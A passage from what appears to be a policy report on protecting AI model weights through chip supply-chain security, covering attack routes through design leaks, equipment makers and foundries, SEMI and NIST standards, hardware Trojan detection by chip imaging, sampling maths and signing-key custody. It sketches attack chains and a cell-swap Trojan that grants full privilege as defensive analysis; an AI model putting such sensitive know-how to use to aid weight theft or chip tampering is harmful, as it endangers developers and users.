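A careful operator has a better chance of detecting a compromised controller than an altered circuit. The controller's firmware is a file the operator can compare with a trusted copy, and a management network carries so little traffic that a large transfer would stand out. The US government has begun to treat these components as a distinct problem. According to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, NIST's public draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) covers threats to firmware integrity and vulnerabilities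 in AI accelerators.

### Stolen design documents

In 2021, criminals broke into Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, and published some of its files. Security researchers who studied the leak found serious flaws in remote-management firmware that many manufacturers use. RAND notes that the flaws put millions of servers at risk. The researchers reported the flaws, but a spy who found them in the same files would have kept them secret.

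This route is the easiest for an attacker to start, because they only need a copy of the documents from any firm that holds them, including a server maker.

Stealing design documents gives an attacker less than other ways of compromising a supplier, because documents give no access to a data centre and only shorten the search for a flaw. The attacker still has to find a flaw worth using, get malicious code onto the right server, read the weights and send them out. A designer's private list of unfixed flaws is much more valuable than ordinary circuit plans because it would save the attacker the search.

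Flaws in hardware last longer than flaws in software. TAME, a group of American chip specialists from industry, government and universities, explains in its *Working Groups Report* (2019) that software makers usually get up to 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, but chip companies often need longer. Sometimes a recall is the only remedy, and many vulnerable machines stay in use because the manufacturer cannot trace them all. The group also warned that details of one flaw can help attackers find others.

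At the 2024 workshop that Rekhi and colleagues describe, Peter Mell of NIST said he had found little public evidence of hardware bugs, compared with thousands of software bugs a year. Chips may contain fewer bugs, but outsiders can also rarely examine their designs. If secrecy explains much of the gap, stolen documents could reveal many flaws that nobody has looked for.

A company may notice that its files have been stolen, as Nvidia did in 2022, but nobody can observe what the thief learns from them. The next sign may be an attack on a customer. Any flaw the thief finds is likely to exist in every chip of the same design until the designer fixes it.

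### From an equipment maker into a foundry

An attacker inside ASML or Tokyo Electron is still a long way from any model. To steal weights, the attacker would have to complete six further steps:

1. Use the equipment maker's service credentials or software updates to reach a machine inside a foundry.
2. Move from that machine to the systems that hold chip designs or prepare photomasks.
3. Alter a particular customer's chip without ruining it or failing the foundry's tests.
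4. Wait for the altered chips to reach the right AI developer.
5. Read the weights from inside the chip.
6. Get them out of the data centre.

If each of the six steps had an even chance of success, the attack would succeed about once in 64 attempts. The real odds are unknown, and a patient attacker can retry some steps, but the example shows how quickly the chance of success falls as the number of required steps grows.

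TSMC's 2018 virus outbreak shows that malicious code can get into a foundry by accident, on a newly delivered machine. No publicly confirmed attack has gone on from there to reach a foundry's design files. An attacker who controlled a production machine would also struggle to add a circuit, because the machine prints whatever pattern is on the photomask. Spoiling wafers would be much easier. Machines that write the photomasks are an exception because they handle the chip's layout, so compromising their makers would bring an attacker a step closer to the weights.

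The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges at Natanz. RAND cites a press report that the attackers first compromised five suppliers and set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant. States are evidently willing to work through a chain of suppliers to reach a target they value highly. But the Stuxnet attackers wanted to damage machinery. The equivalent here would be halting TSMC's production, which requires only the first step on the list, or perhaps the first two.

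An equipment maker's security therefore matters more for keeping factories running and protecting process recipes than for protecting weights. An attack through an equipment maker is also more likely to be detected than one by a shorter route, because the equipment maker, the foundry and the AI developer could each notice it.

### Which firms could close each route

In the table, "yes" means a firm controls a point where it could stop the attack, and "partly" means it could only make the attack harder. The table omits AI developers because their main defence, a limit on outgoing data, helps against all five routes.

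| Route | Chip designer | Foundry | Equipment maker | Server assembler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered circuit | Yes, before tapeout | Yes, after tapeout | No | No |
| Malicious firmware with a genuine signature | Yes, by protecting its signing keys | No | No | No |
| Compromised server component | Partly, by keeping the server out of the accelerator's memory | No | No | Yes, by securing firmware and shipping |
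| Stolen design documents | Yes, by guarding its files and fixing known flaws | Partly, by guarding customers' layouts | No | Partly, by guarding the documents it receives |
| Equipment maker used to enter a foundry | No | Yes, by isolating machines from design systems | Yes, by protecting service credentials and updates | No |

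## Security requirements for makers of chip-factory equipment

SEMI, the trade association of chipmakers and their suppliers, publishes the main security standards for chip-factory machines. E187 covers how a supplier designs and prepares a machine, E188 covers how the supplier delivers and services it, and E191 covers what the machine's computers report about their software. The three standards mostly set product security duties. SEMI describes its standards as voluntary technical agreements, but some buyers, including TSMC, make E187 a condition of purchase.

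### Why factory machines are hard to secure

A modern chip factory runs 8,000 to 15,000 networked computers and other devices, according to a briefing by the security firm TXOne Networks in Mynavi News' *半導体工場で求められるセキュリティ対策、重要なのはサプライチェーンとしての考え方* (2022). Many sit inside production machines that can stay in use for decades, but operating systems stop receiving security updates after four to six years on average, according to SEMI's *Legacy Software Is Not an IT Issue*. Microsoft stopped updating Windows XP in 2014, yet suppliers kept installing it on new machines.

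Updating a machine can also disrupt production, since installing a patch usually means stopping the machine. The supplier has tested its control software with a particular version of the operating system, and a patch that changes how the software behaves could spoil wafers. Micron has said that one of its memory processes has more than 1,000 steps, so one faulty machine can waste the work of many others. SEMI's *Quick Start Guide to New Cybersecurity Standard E187* (2022) points out that equipment contracts often outlast the operating system, so the supplier may have no more updates to offer before the contract ends.

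Factories cannot simply seal these machines off, because the supplier's engineers service them by bringing in laptops and USB drives or by connecting remotely. TXOne also warned that many factories have "flat" networks, in which an infected machine can reach most of the others.

The commands that control production are easy to fake. Factories send them through SECS/GEM, a set of messaging standards whose designers assumed that everyone on the network could be trusted. According to PacketViper, which sells a filter for such commands, a machine carries out any correctly formed command it receives, including one to load a new recipe.

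### The 12 requirements of E187

TSMC took the lead in promoting the E187 standard after a computer virus outbreak at the company in 2018. Amano's *SEMI Publishes First Cybersecurity Standards* lists Leon Chang of TSMC and Ares Cho of the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a Taiwanese research body, as leaders of the E187 task force. SEMI published the standard in January 2022. It covers only the Windows and Linux computers in production machines and in the automated systems that carry wafers between them.

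金田 (2025), in *SEMI E187スタンダード 概要と実施例の紹介*, explained to a Japanese working group on the chip industry what a supplier has to show for each requirement:

| No. | Area | What the supplier must do | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operating system | Ship a version with at least one year of support left | List of versions and end-of-support dates |
| 2 | Operating system | Document how to install security patches | Update instructions and release notes |
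| 3 | Network | Avoid unencrypted protocols such as HTTP, FTP and telnet | Recording of the machine's network traffic |
| 4 | Network | Document the machine's connections and what each is for | Network diagram and a scan showing that unused ports are closed |
| 5 | Endpoint protection | Scan for known vulnerabilities and leave none that scores 9.0 or more out of 10 | Scanner report |
| 6 | Endpoint protection | Scan for malware and find none | Scanner report |
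| 7 | Endpoint protection | Identify anti-malware software that works on the machine | Recommended settings and results of a trial |
| 8 | Endpoint protection | Turn off unused connections, utilities and services | List of everything left on, with reasons |
| 9 | Endpoint protection | Create separate accounts for roles such as operator and maintenance engineer | Screenshot of the accounts |
| 10 | Endpoint protection | Identify every user and limit what each can do | Demonstration to an examiner |
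| 11 | Monitoring | Let authorised users read the security logs | Screenshots of the logs |
| 12 | Monitoring | Record what happened, when, and under which account | Log entries for logins, changed settings and errors |

Suppliers must sell equipment with a supported operating system, and they cannot meet this requirement by putting a network filter in front of an outdated machine. The requirement is weaker after delivery, when the chipmaker decides whether to install updates. A machine that arrived with only one year of support left and ran the same operating system for 20 years would go 19 years without security updates. The *Quick Start Guide* therefore recommends an operating system that is at most two years old.

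Encryption stops an intruder on the factory network from reading passwords sent over it. The factory's security staff can use the list of connections to learn what normal traffic looks like.

Half of the requirements cover endpoint protection, which means securing the individual computers. The vulnerability limit of 9.0 excludes only flaws in the "critical" band of the standard severity scale. The main Windows flaw that WannaCry used scores slightly below 9.0 in the US government's vulnerability database, so a machine with that flaw could have passed. The malware scan would probably have found the virus itself, which was well known by 2018. Suppliers must also justify each service they leave running, and "Windows default" is not an acceptable reason. They must also watch for updates that turn services back on.

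The *Quick Start Guide* warns that staff cannot realistically compare billions of log entries by hand during an attack, so a chipmaker needs software to do it.

### From the supplier's plant to the factory floor

An etching machine built by a Japanese company for a foundry in Taiwan might have a Windows computer that stores the recipes and runs the operator's screen. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers, would open the gas valves and drive the pumps. E187 covers the Windows computer from the design stage onwards but not the PLCs, even though malicious code in a PLC could ruin wafers.

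Before the machine leaves the plant, the company collects its E187 evidence and scans the machine for malware under E188. A task force led by engineers from Intel and the software company Cimetrix drafted E188, which SEMI published in February 2022. According to Mynavi News, E188 covers programmable logic controllers (PLCs), while E187 does not.

The supplier's engineers install the machine at the foundry using their own laptops and drives. E188 requires the supplier to scan the devices its engineers use for maintenance and to control network and removable-media access to the machine. The supplier must also document the machine's configuration to keep insecure settings out of the factory network.

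E191, which SEMI published in October 2024, applies once the machine is connected. The foundry's central computer can retrieve the identifier of each computer in the machine, along with the maker, name, version and build number of its operating system. Fuchigami and Dunne explain in *New SEMI Cybersecurity Standards Address the Challenges of Diverse Computing Devices* that a factory can use this information to count the computers that no longer receive security updates. Dunne is a product security engineer at Applied Materials, so suppliers contributed to this standard as well.

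The first version of E191 does not include a list of installed patches, which SEMI plans to add. It also leaves out computers that the factory provides, such as those that schedule production, according to PDF Solutions' *Introduction to SEMI E191*. The same source mentions work on other reporting methods for computers that cannot use the SECS message format.

A few years later, the Windows computer's hard disk fails and an engineer brings a replacement. A new disk can carry malware as easily as a new machine can, so E188 also covers such repairs and upgrades. When Microsoft stops updating that version of Windows, E191 will let the foundry see that the machine is out of date, but somebody still has to decide whether to upgrade it, isolate it or accept the risk.

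### How suppliers prove that they comply

A supplier can start by checking its own machine against a 12-item checklist that SEMI's cybersecurity committee in Taiwan released in 2023. The supplier marks each item as met, not met or not applicable. 金田 said that besides a written procedure, the supplier needs a criterion for passing, a record that someone carried out the procedure, and the result.

Outside verification began as a programme called Verification of Conformity. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and SEMI launched an official certification scheme on 18 December 2025, with TSMC and the packaging company ASE among their partners, according to the ministry's *Taiwan Advances Democratic Supply Chain Cybersecurity*. The scheme took effect on 23 March 2026.

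Under the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026), a laboratory in Taiwan tests a machine, and a separate certification body reviews the test report and decides whether to issue a certificate. The Taiwan Accreditation Foundation checks that both are competent. The ministry and SEMI own the scheme but may not influence individual decisions.

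A certificate lasts three years. The certification body must check the product at least once in that time and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if it finds a problem. People who assess test reports need a degree, more than a year of cybersecurity work, six hours of courses and experience of one earlier assessment. These qualifications are probably enough to judge a scanner report, but not to find an implant that a state has hidden in control software.

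Suppliers must tell the certification body about any modification to a certified machine, and a significant change to its security functions requires new tests. If the certification body applied this rule to routine security patches, the paperwork could discourage suppliers from issuing them quickly. In *From Compliance to Trust*, a talk at the industry fair SEMICON Taiwan, ITRI's Wei-Chung Hwang discussed change management and how a certificate applies to particular models, versions and configurations. He argued that trust requires more than a one-time test.

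The first test laboratory opened in August 2026 at Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry. Two Taiwanese suppliers, C Sun and Delta Electronics, submitted the first machines for testing, and a Japanese equipment maker had enquired, according to UDN's *半導體設備資安防線 全球首座SEMI E187實驗室啟用*. Nobody had yet received a certificate under the official scheme. The digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, said the next steps were to establish the first certification body and issue the first marks, according to UDN's *半導體資安認證 首家SEMI E187實驗室啟用*.

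At least three suppliers had already announced E187 approvals outside the official scheme. Delta announced one in April 2025 for a machine that measures the edges of wafers. A year later the testing company SGS approved products from Leonton and Antaira. Antaira's products are network switches, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Antaira Technologies achieves SEMI E187 certification for semiconductor cybersecurity*. A factory machine does not comply just because it contains an approved switch. Kontron AIS, which sells software to equipment makers, explains in *SEMI E187* that only the equipment maker can declare compliance, and only for the complete system. None of the three suppliers is among the world's largest equipment makers, so these approvals are weak evidence about the machines that make AI chips.

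### Old machines and remote engineers

SEMI wrote E187 for new machines. If a factory replaced 5% of its machines each year after the standard was published, only about a quarter would be new enough to meet it after five years. A newly built factory could install compliant machines throughout, but PacketViper says much of the equipment already in use cannot meet modern security requirements. The company benefits from that claim, although SEMI's own account of Windows XP supports it. Chipmakers can put filters in front of old machines or move them to separate networks. Factory-wide guidance, such as the voluntary profile that NIST (2026) is revising, covers such measures.

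Remote servicing is harder to secure with a product standard. E188 calls for controls on network access, and E187 requires separate accounts and logs. But an attacker who has stolen an engineer's credentials would log in to that engineer's account, and the log would show what looked like an ordinary service session. To prevent that, the equipment maker has to protect the credentials in its own offices and revoke them when staff leave, which E187 does not require.

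### The supplier's own network

In TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Sets New Cybersecurity Standards for Chip Suppliers*, Lin said E187 is meant to stop hackers from breaking into one company in the supply chain and using it to attack TSMC. E187 covers the machines that such a company ships, but not the company's own network. According to 金田, the standard has no requirements on staff training, incident response, physical security or the supplier's own suppliers. A company could meet all 12 requirements and still lose its machine designs to a spy, or suffer a ransomware attack like the one on MKS Instruments. The standard also would not have stopped the Tokyo Electron employee who stole TSMC's secrets.

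SEMI addresses enterprise security separately. Its Taiwanese committee, with members from TSMC and other chipmakers, produced a questionnaire that suppliers use to assess their own security. Another SEMI group has since introduced the Standardized Semiconductor Cyber Assessment, which lets a supplier answer a single questionnaire and provide evidence of its security measures. According to Business News Wales' *Swansea Researchers Help Strengthen Cybersecurity Across Semiconductor Supply Chain*, researchers at Swansea University are working out what evidence the assessment should require and planned workshops with industry in March 2026. The assessment's value will depend on whether anyone inspects the supplier's network or only reads its documents.

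### Common malware and state attackers

The scans in E187 find known flaws and malware, so they are well suited to preventing another accident like the one in 2018. But a state attacker can use an unpublished flaw or write malware that no scanner recognises. An attacker already inside the supplier's software-development systems, like the SolarWinds intruders, could add malicious code to the genuine control software. The supplier would then scan the finished machine, find nothing and report in good faith that it had passed.

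E187 would still hinder such an attacker a little, because closed ports and restricted accounts make it harder to move around the factory. Good logs also help investigators afterwards. But the only E187 requirement that 金田 lists under integrity and authenticity is encrypted file transfer. None of the 12 requirements obliges a supplier to prove that nobody has tampered with its control software.

Amano, who ran SEMI's standards programme, called E187 a common minimum and expected its requirements to change as new malware appeared. SEMI has never presented it as a defence against states. Equipment makers have practical reasons to prefer a modest standard. 金田 reported that E187 takes a fair amount of work but costs little beyond the document and a vulnerability scanner, and that its purely technical requirements make it easy to start with. Suppliers also face growing pressure to meet IEC 62443,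 an international series of security standards for industrial control systems, according to *IEC 62443 in Equipment Security Implementation*.

SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2024) proposes a major revision that would bring E187 closer to IEC 62443. The new version would cover more operating systems, application security and better gateways for secure access, which could improve remote servicing. It would also sort requirements into three of the four IEC security levels, which are separate from RAND's. It would omit the fourth level, which is meant to protect against highly motivated attackers with extensive resources, the closest match to a state attacker. SEMI aimed to approve the revision by the end of 2025, but its online shop lists the January 2022 version as current.

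## Security requirements for foundries

A foundry whose machines all meet E187 could still lose its customers' designs or deliver altered chips. It also has to secure the networks, staff and data around those machines, and give customers some reason to believe that each chip matches their design. Governments have written voluntary guidance on plant security. To guard against altered chips, customers depend mostly on file controls and testing, and the US military also restricts who may make its custom chips.

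### NIST's profile for chip plants

The American guidance is NIST IR 8546, a "community profile" for semiconductor manufacturing. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists security outcomes that suit any organisation, and a profile adapts them to one industry. The US national cybersecurity plan asked NIST and other agencies for guidance on making chips securely. NIST developed the profile with a consortium run by SEMI, according to NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Semiconductor Manufacturing*.

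*Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile* (Lynn, Baks and colleagues, 2025, first public draft) divides a chipmaker's systems into three domains. Equipment and tooling means the production machines and their software. The fab environment is the clean room and the operational technology that runs it. Enterprise IT includes the office network and the software that manages production and tracks every batch of wafers. Data moves constantly between these domains, so an intruder who gets in through an office account may be able to reach production.

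The drafting team included staff from Intel and from the equipment makers ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. No one from TSMC, the foundry that makes most AI chips, is listed as an author or named contributor.

The profile follows the framework's six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each function contains a set of outcomes. Four of the framework's outcomes show what a foundry would have to achieve, with an illustration of each:

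| Function | Outcome | What it could mean in a foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Keep a current map of permitted network connections and data flows | Staff can spot an etching machine that contacts the server holding customers' designs |
| Protect | Limit each person's access to what the job requires, and review it | An engineer who works on etching cannot open files about other steps |
| Detect | Monitor what outside service providers do | Staff notice when an equipment maker's engineer copies files unrelated to the repair |
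| Recover | Check backups before restoring from them | The plant does not reload a recipe that an intruder has altered |

Each foundry chooses how to reach each outcome, so two plants could both claim to restrict staff access while applying very different rules. E187, by contrast, sets a pass mark for several of its requirements, such as the limit on severe vulnerabilities.

Lynn and colleagues explain that ordinary security advice suits chip plants poorly for reasons beyond their unpatched old machines. A plant can spare far less time than an office for a planned outage to rehearse its recovery from an attack. Chipmakers also have to share secrets with customers and suppliers, so they cannot keep all their sensitive information in-house.

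### The second draft

The first draft named five objectives: protecting the environment, protecting people, meeting production goals, maintaining chip quality and protecting sensitive information. Tables showed which outcomes were critical to each objective. Lynn and colleagues suspected they had marked too many as critical, because they had carried over judgements from NIST's older profile for manufacturers in general.

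NIST released the second public draft on 2 December 2026 and removed those tables. It also revised the guidance on individual outcomes, refined how the chip profile relates to the new draft of the general manufacturing profile, and clarified that the chip profile is voluntary and non-regulatory. The comment period runs until 4 March 2027, two years after the first draft appeared.

Removing the tables probably makes the document more honest, but it also removes the guidance on what a plant should do first. Stating that the profile is voluntary changes little in law, since NIST had already called it voluntary in the first draft. NIST made its changes in response to comments, so some companies may have worried that customers or regulators would treat the profile as mandatory.

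A larger gap is in protecting the chips themselves. The first draft focused on keeping production running and managing risk, and it expressly left out specific measures for protecting chip designs. It also included little on provenance records, which trace a chip back through its manufacture. Lynn and colleagues expected to add these records in a later draft, but NIST did not list them among the significant changes in December. A foundry could therefore follow the profile closely and still have no evidence to show a customer that a chip had not been altered.

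### Japan's guidelines

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published guidelines on OT security for semiconductor device factories in October 2025. The guidelines draw on NIST's framework and SEMI's machine standards and, like NIST's profile, are voluntary. They are mainly for chipmakers and concentrate on production systems, whereas NIST's profile also covers equipment makers and office IT.

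The Japanese guidelines explicitly cover state-backed attackers, which makes them more relevant to espionage against foundries. But they deal with factory security, so they do not provide a way to prove that a finished chip is genuine.

### Protecting design files and masks

A customer sends the foundry its finished layout as a file that describes the shapes on every layer. An attacker could change that file in transit, in the system that receives it, or in storage, and an employee who handles working copies could change it too. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person could swap a few circuit elements for others from the foundry's library. Colleagues would then unknowingly carry the change through to the finished chip, because nothing about the production process would look unusual.

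Dorschel and colleagues recommend that foundries authenticate each submitted file, protect it against alteration, restrict who can open it and log every change. To authenticate a layout, the designer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file and sign the fingerprint. If anyone later alters a single shape, the file no longer matches the fingerprint.

The fingerprint protects the layout file only until the foundry starts modifying it. Foundries adjust layouts before making masks, partly to compensate for light distorting very fine patterns, so the version that reaches the mask maker legitimately differs from the one the customer signed. The foundry therefore needs to record each adjustment and separately check that the adjusted layout still describes the same circuit. Ideally, someone other than the person who made the change approves it.

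Mask shops inspect a finished mask by comparing it with the file they wrote it from. This can reveal a change made while writing the mask, but not an earlier change to the file, because the mask and the file would still match.

Access logs help against design tampering only if someone reads them quickly, because a person might need to open a file only once to alter it. The Tokyo Electron leak, by contrast, went on for up to two years.

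### Electrical tests and side channels

Foundries and packaging firms already test chips by feeding in electrical signals and checking the results. These tests are good at finding manufacturing defects, which appear in random places and usually break something, but the tests are unlikely to activate a Trojan with a rare trigger. If the trigger were one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers per second would need about 585 years to try them all.

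A laboratory can also look for a Trojan's side effects, such as differences in power use or electromagnetic emissions between a suspect chip and chips it believes are clean. These differences can reveal a Trojan without activating it, since even idle circuits may draw a little power.

However, genuine chips differ slightly from one another, and a small Trojan can hide within that variation. The Sorbonne team's Wi-Fi Trojan, for example, caused no appreciable change in power consumption. The laboratory also needs chips it knows are clean. If someone altered the mask, every chip made from it contains the same Trojan, so comparing those chips with one another won't reveal it.

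Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical and power testing because it is cheaper than physical inspection and leaves the chip usable, but they do not consider it a substitute for looking at the circuits.

### Comparing a chip with its design

Taking pictures of a chip's circuits usually destroys the chip. X-rays can image a chip intact, but the sharpest X-ray methods need a particle accelerator, and infrared light cannot show enough detail. Laboratories therefore grind or etch the chip until the relevant layer is exposed, then photograph that layer with an electron microscope. Software then compares the pictures with the design file.

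The best-known public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) by Endres Puschner and colleagues in Bochum, Germany. They examined four chips, each made with a newer process and finer features than the last (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). The team could not add Trojans to finished chips, so one researcher changed the design files instead, creating 40 differences between the designs and the chips. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

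Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports finding 37 of the 40 manipulations. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers use to build a chip.

Dorschel and colleagues returned to the same images with a better method. They looked at the pattern of vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright spots, and averaged up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise. Their software flags a cell when its spots fit some other type clearly better than the type named in the design. They retested 24 of the 40 changes, those in which one standard cell replaced another:

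| Process | Changes tested | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Missed in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 |

The newer method found every change, including the three that the earlier one missed. It raised many false alarms at 65 nanometres because the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together, since they fail for different reasons.

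### Cells that look alike

The perfect score in 2026 is weak evidence that a careful attacker would be caught, because Puschner's team did not choose replacements for their resemblance to the originals. Dorschel and colleagues compared all cells of the same width but different function and found some pairs with identical via patterns: five in the 28-nanometre library, one each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries, and none in the 65-nanometre library. Most of the closest matches were a cell and its logical opposite, so swapping them would reverse the cell's output.

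Sharper images of the same layer would not solve this problem, because the via patterns are the same. More elaborate imaging can reveal differences in the chemical treatment of the silicon, but Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging a whole chip this way to be expensive and difficult.

To see what an attacker could gain, researchers altered the design of a small open-source processor. Two swapped cells in the 28-nanometre version made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read protected memory. The researchers did not manufacture the altered processor. The change was also crude, and somebody would notice it as soon as an ordinary program accessed something forbidden. A Trojan that waited for a trigger would need many more changes.

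A designer can defend against this by setting its software not to use the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but the design would contain no lookalike for it to replace. In the 28-nanometre test, the restriction increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and slowed its timing by 0.047%.

Foundries could remove the problem for all customers, because chip designers normally use a cell library approved for the foundry's process. Dorschel and colleagues want library makers to guarantee a minimum visible difference between cells. This would be an unusually clear product security duty for a foundry, since a customer could check the library before starting a design.

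### Leading-edge accelerators

The Bochum results stop at 28 nanometres, several generations behind the processes used for leading AI accelerators. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart as features shrink, but their evidence for a steady trend is weak. Average similarity was almost the same at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres and rose only at 28, and they examined only one library from each generation.

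The number of circuits on a chip is a more certain problem. The 2023 study produced about one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. An accelerator contains tens of billions of transistors, so a billion cells is a reasonable illustrative figure. At the study's rate, a chip that size would produce more than 330,000 false alarms, and an analyst who spent one minute on each would need almost three years of full-time work.

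Finer features also make chips harder to photograph. On the 28-nanometre chip, one speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. Some of the newest processes run power wiring across the back of the chip, the side the Bochum team photographed, so a laboratory would first have to remove that wiring without damaging the circuits beneath.

Better equipment may make up for some of this loss. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum mentioned microscopes built specially for chips and the use of a clean room, and hoped that machine learning would improve detection. Computing is not the main obstacle, since at 28 nanometres Dorschel and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a laptop and two to four hours of manual review once they had the images.

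Scaling up verification remains a research problem. According to NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026), experts at a NIST workshop in January 2026 made faster and broader verification one of five priorities, alongside components that buyers can verify. They suggested AI-assisted analysis as one possible approach.

An AI developer would need the chip designer's help to check a chip by imaging, since it does not have the design file. Imaging also cannot find a Trojan inserted before tapeout, because the chip would match its design.

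### How many chips to examine

Since imaging destroys chips, a buyer can examine only a sample. If a fraction *p* of the chips are altered and the buyer picks *n* at random, the chance of including at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose 1% of the chips in a large delivery are altered. A random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing an altered chip, and the buyer needs about 300 for a 95% chance. The chance of detecting one is this high only if the laboratory always recognises an altered chip. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of detection with 300 chips falls from 95% to 78%, and the buyer has to destroy about 600 in testing to get back to 95%.

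A state attacker would probably alter far fewer chips. If 10 chips in 100,000 are altered, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including an altered chip. To raise that chance to 95%, the laboratory would have to destroy about 26,000 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost nearly $800 million.

Sampling works better when the buyer can focus on the delivery most likely to contain altered chips. If all 10 altered chips had gone to one AI developer in a delivery of 1,000, a sample of 100 from that delivery would have about a 65% chance of including at least one. The developer should therefore test its own deliveries, since a foundry's check on its total output could easily miss a targeted attack. Even so, finding no altered chips in the sample would leave considerable doubt about the other 900.

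### When the mask is altered

If a mask has been altered, every chip printed from it contains the change, so a laboratory needs to examine only one chip and can spend months on it. The difficulty is recognising the change. If the Trojan uses a cell that the laboratory cannot distinguish from a legitimate one, examining another 300 identical chips will not help.

For this reason, money for protecting against altered masks is better spent on comparing a few chips thoroughly with the design than on checking a large sample. The foundry should also repeat the comparison when it replaces a mask, because a clean chip from the old mask doesn't show that the new mask is unaltered.

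Detecting whether individual chips were altered after manufacture, or swapped for others during shipping, requires checking every unit. Buyers can do this with quick checks that leave the chip intact, such as attestation and inspection of the packaging, although these are weaker than imaging.

### Trusted suppliers for American defence chips

The US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, tries to reduce the need for such tests by controlling who makes its chips. DoD Instruction 5200.44 requires certain systems to use a trusted supplier for chips custom-made for a specific military use. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredits the supplier's processes. The rule appears in an archived 2016 version of the instruction, and NDIA, a defence industry association, still hosted slides quoting it in 2023.

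Accreditation covers the organisation and how it operates, so it is more like an enterprise security duty than a test of the finished chip. It may deter tampering by an outsider or an employee, but an accredited foundry can still make a mistake or hire a spy.

Trusted suppliers have struggled to keep up with advances in chipmaking. GlobalFoundries, for many years the programme's most important foundry, stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to expand secure production of leading-edge chips for defence, which suggests that the existing suppliers could not meet the need.

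The rule would not cover commercial AI chips even if a leading-edge foundry were accredited. It applies to chips designed, manufactured or tailored for a particular military purpose, whereas Nvidia designs its accelerators for general sale. An AI developer that buys those accelerators for its own data centre is even further outside the rule's scope.

Guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA) relies more on examining threats to each chip. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) introduced three levels of hardware assurance for custom chips. NSA assigns a level based on how much harm the country would suffer if the system containing the chip failed or an attacker subverted it, and on how important the chip is to that system. A chip in a missile-warning system would presumably need more protection than one in a training simulator.

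In August 2026, NSA added a catalogue that sorts threats to custom chips into 18 categories, with countermeasures. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the categories include threats to design software, circuit blocks from other companies and the designer's own IT systems. NSA also published the first of three planned reports, which gives best practices for the lowest assurance level. The reports will rate each threat by the access, technical complexity and resources an attack requires, much as RAND does for attacks on model weights.

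This approach could be more useful to AI companies than accreditation, because a company can apply the catalogue to any custom chip. Google, for example, designs its own TPUs and could use the catalogue to decide which checks to demand from a foundry. NSA has yet to publish the guidance for the higher levels, which will matter most against state attackers.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would have AI laboratories keep lists of approved manufacturers, assess suppliers continuously, and inspect components for counterfeits and tampering. The draft also calls for a diverse group of suppliers "where feasible". This is barely feasible for leading accelerators because so few foundries can make them, and a laboratory that found TSMC's security inadequate would have almost no alternative.

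## Security requirements for chip designers

An accelerator with no manufacturing defects can still leak model weights if its designer left out a protection or lost control of the firmware signing key. The designer therefore has to secure both its chips and its own network. The SL5 draft details the requirements for the chips.

### Design files and build systems

A chip designer's repositories hold circuit plans, firmware source code and a private list of unfixed flaws. Hardly any engineer needs all three, so the designer can restrict each team to the files it needs. It can also cap how much one account may download. The Lapsus$ gang claimed to have taken a terabyte of data from Nvidia in 2022. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, one stolen account would have needed 100 days to copy that much, and Nvidia might have detected the theft in that time.

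A cap does not protect the list of unfixed flaws, which a thief could copy in seconds. The designer can keep that list on a separate network, because server makers and other partners rarely need it.

Chip designers also need to protect the build system that turns firmware source code into the file the chip runs. If an intruder tampers with that system, as in the SolarWinds attack, the firmware can be compromised even if its source code is clean. A designer can keep the build system off the office network and build each release twice, on machines that different teams administer. Once engineers have removed harmless differences such as timestamps, the two files should match exactly. An intruder would then have to alter both systems in the same way to go unnoticed.

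### Custody of signing keys

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates and stores a secret key and signs files with it, without revealing the key. An intruder who takes over the computer connected to the module can request signatures but cannot copy the key. The designer can stop this misuse by disconnecting the module, whereas an intruder with a copy of the key could keep signing files until chips stop accepting that key.

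The designer can also set the module to sign only when several people approve. Suppose three of five custodians must approve each signature, and a state attacker has a 1% chance of recruiting any given custodian. If each custodian could sign alone, the attacker would have about a 5% chance of success. Requiring three lowers the chance to about 1 in 100,000. The real chance with three would be higher, because custodians who share a manager or a grievance are not independent.

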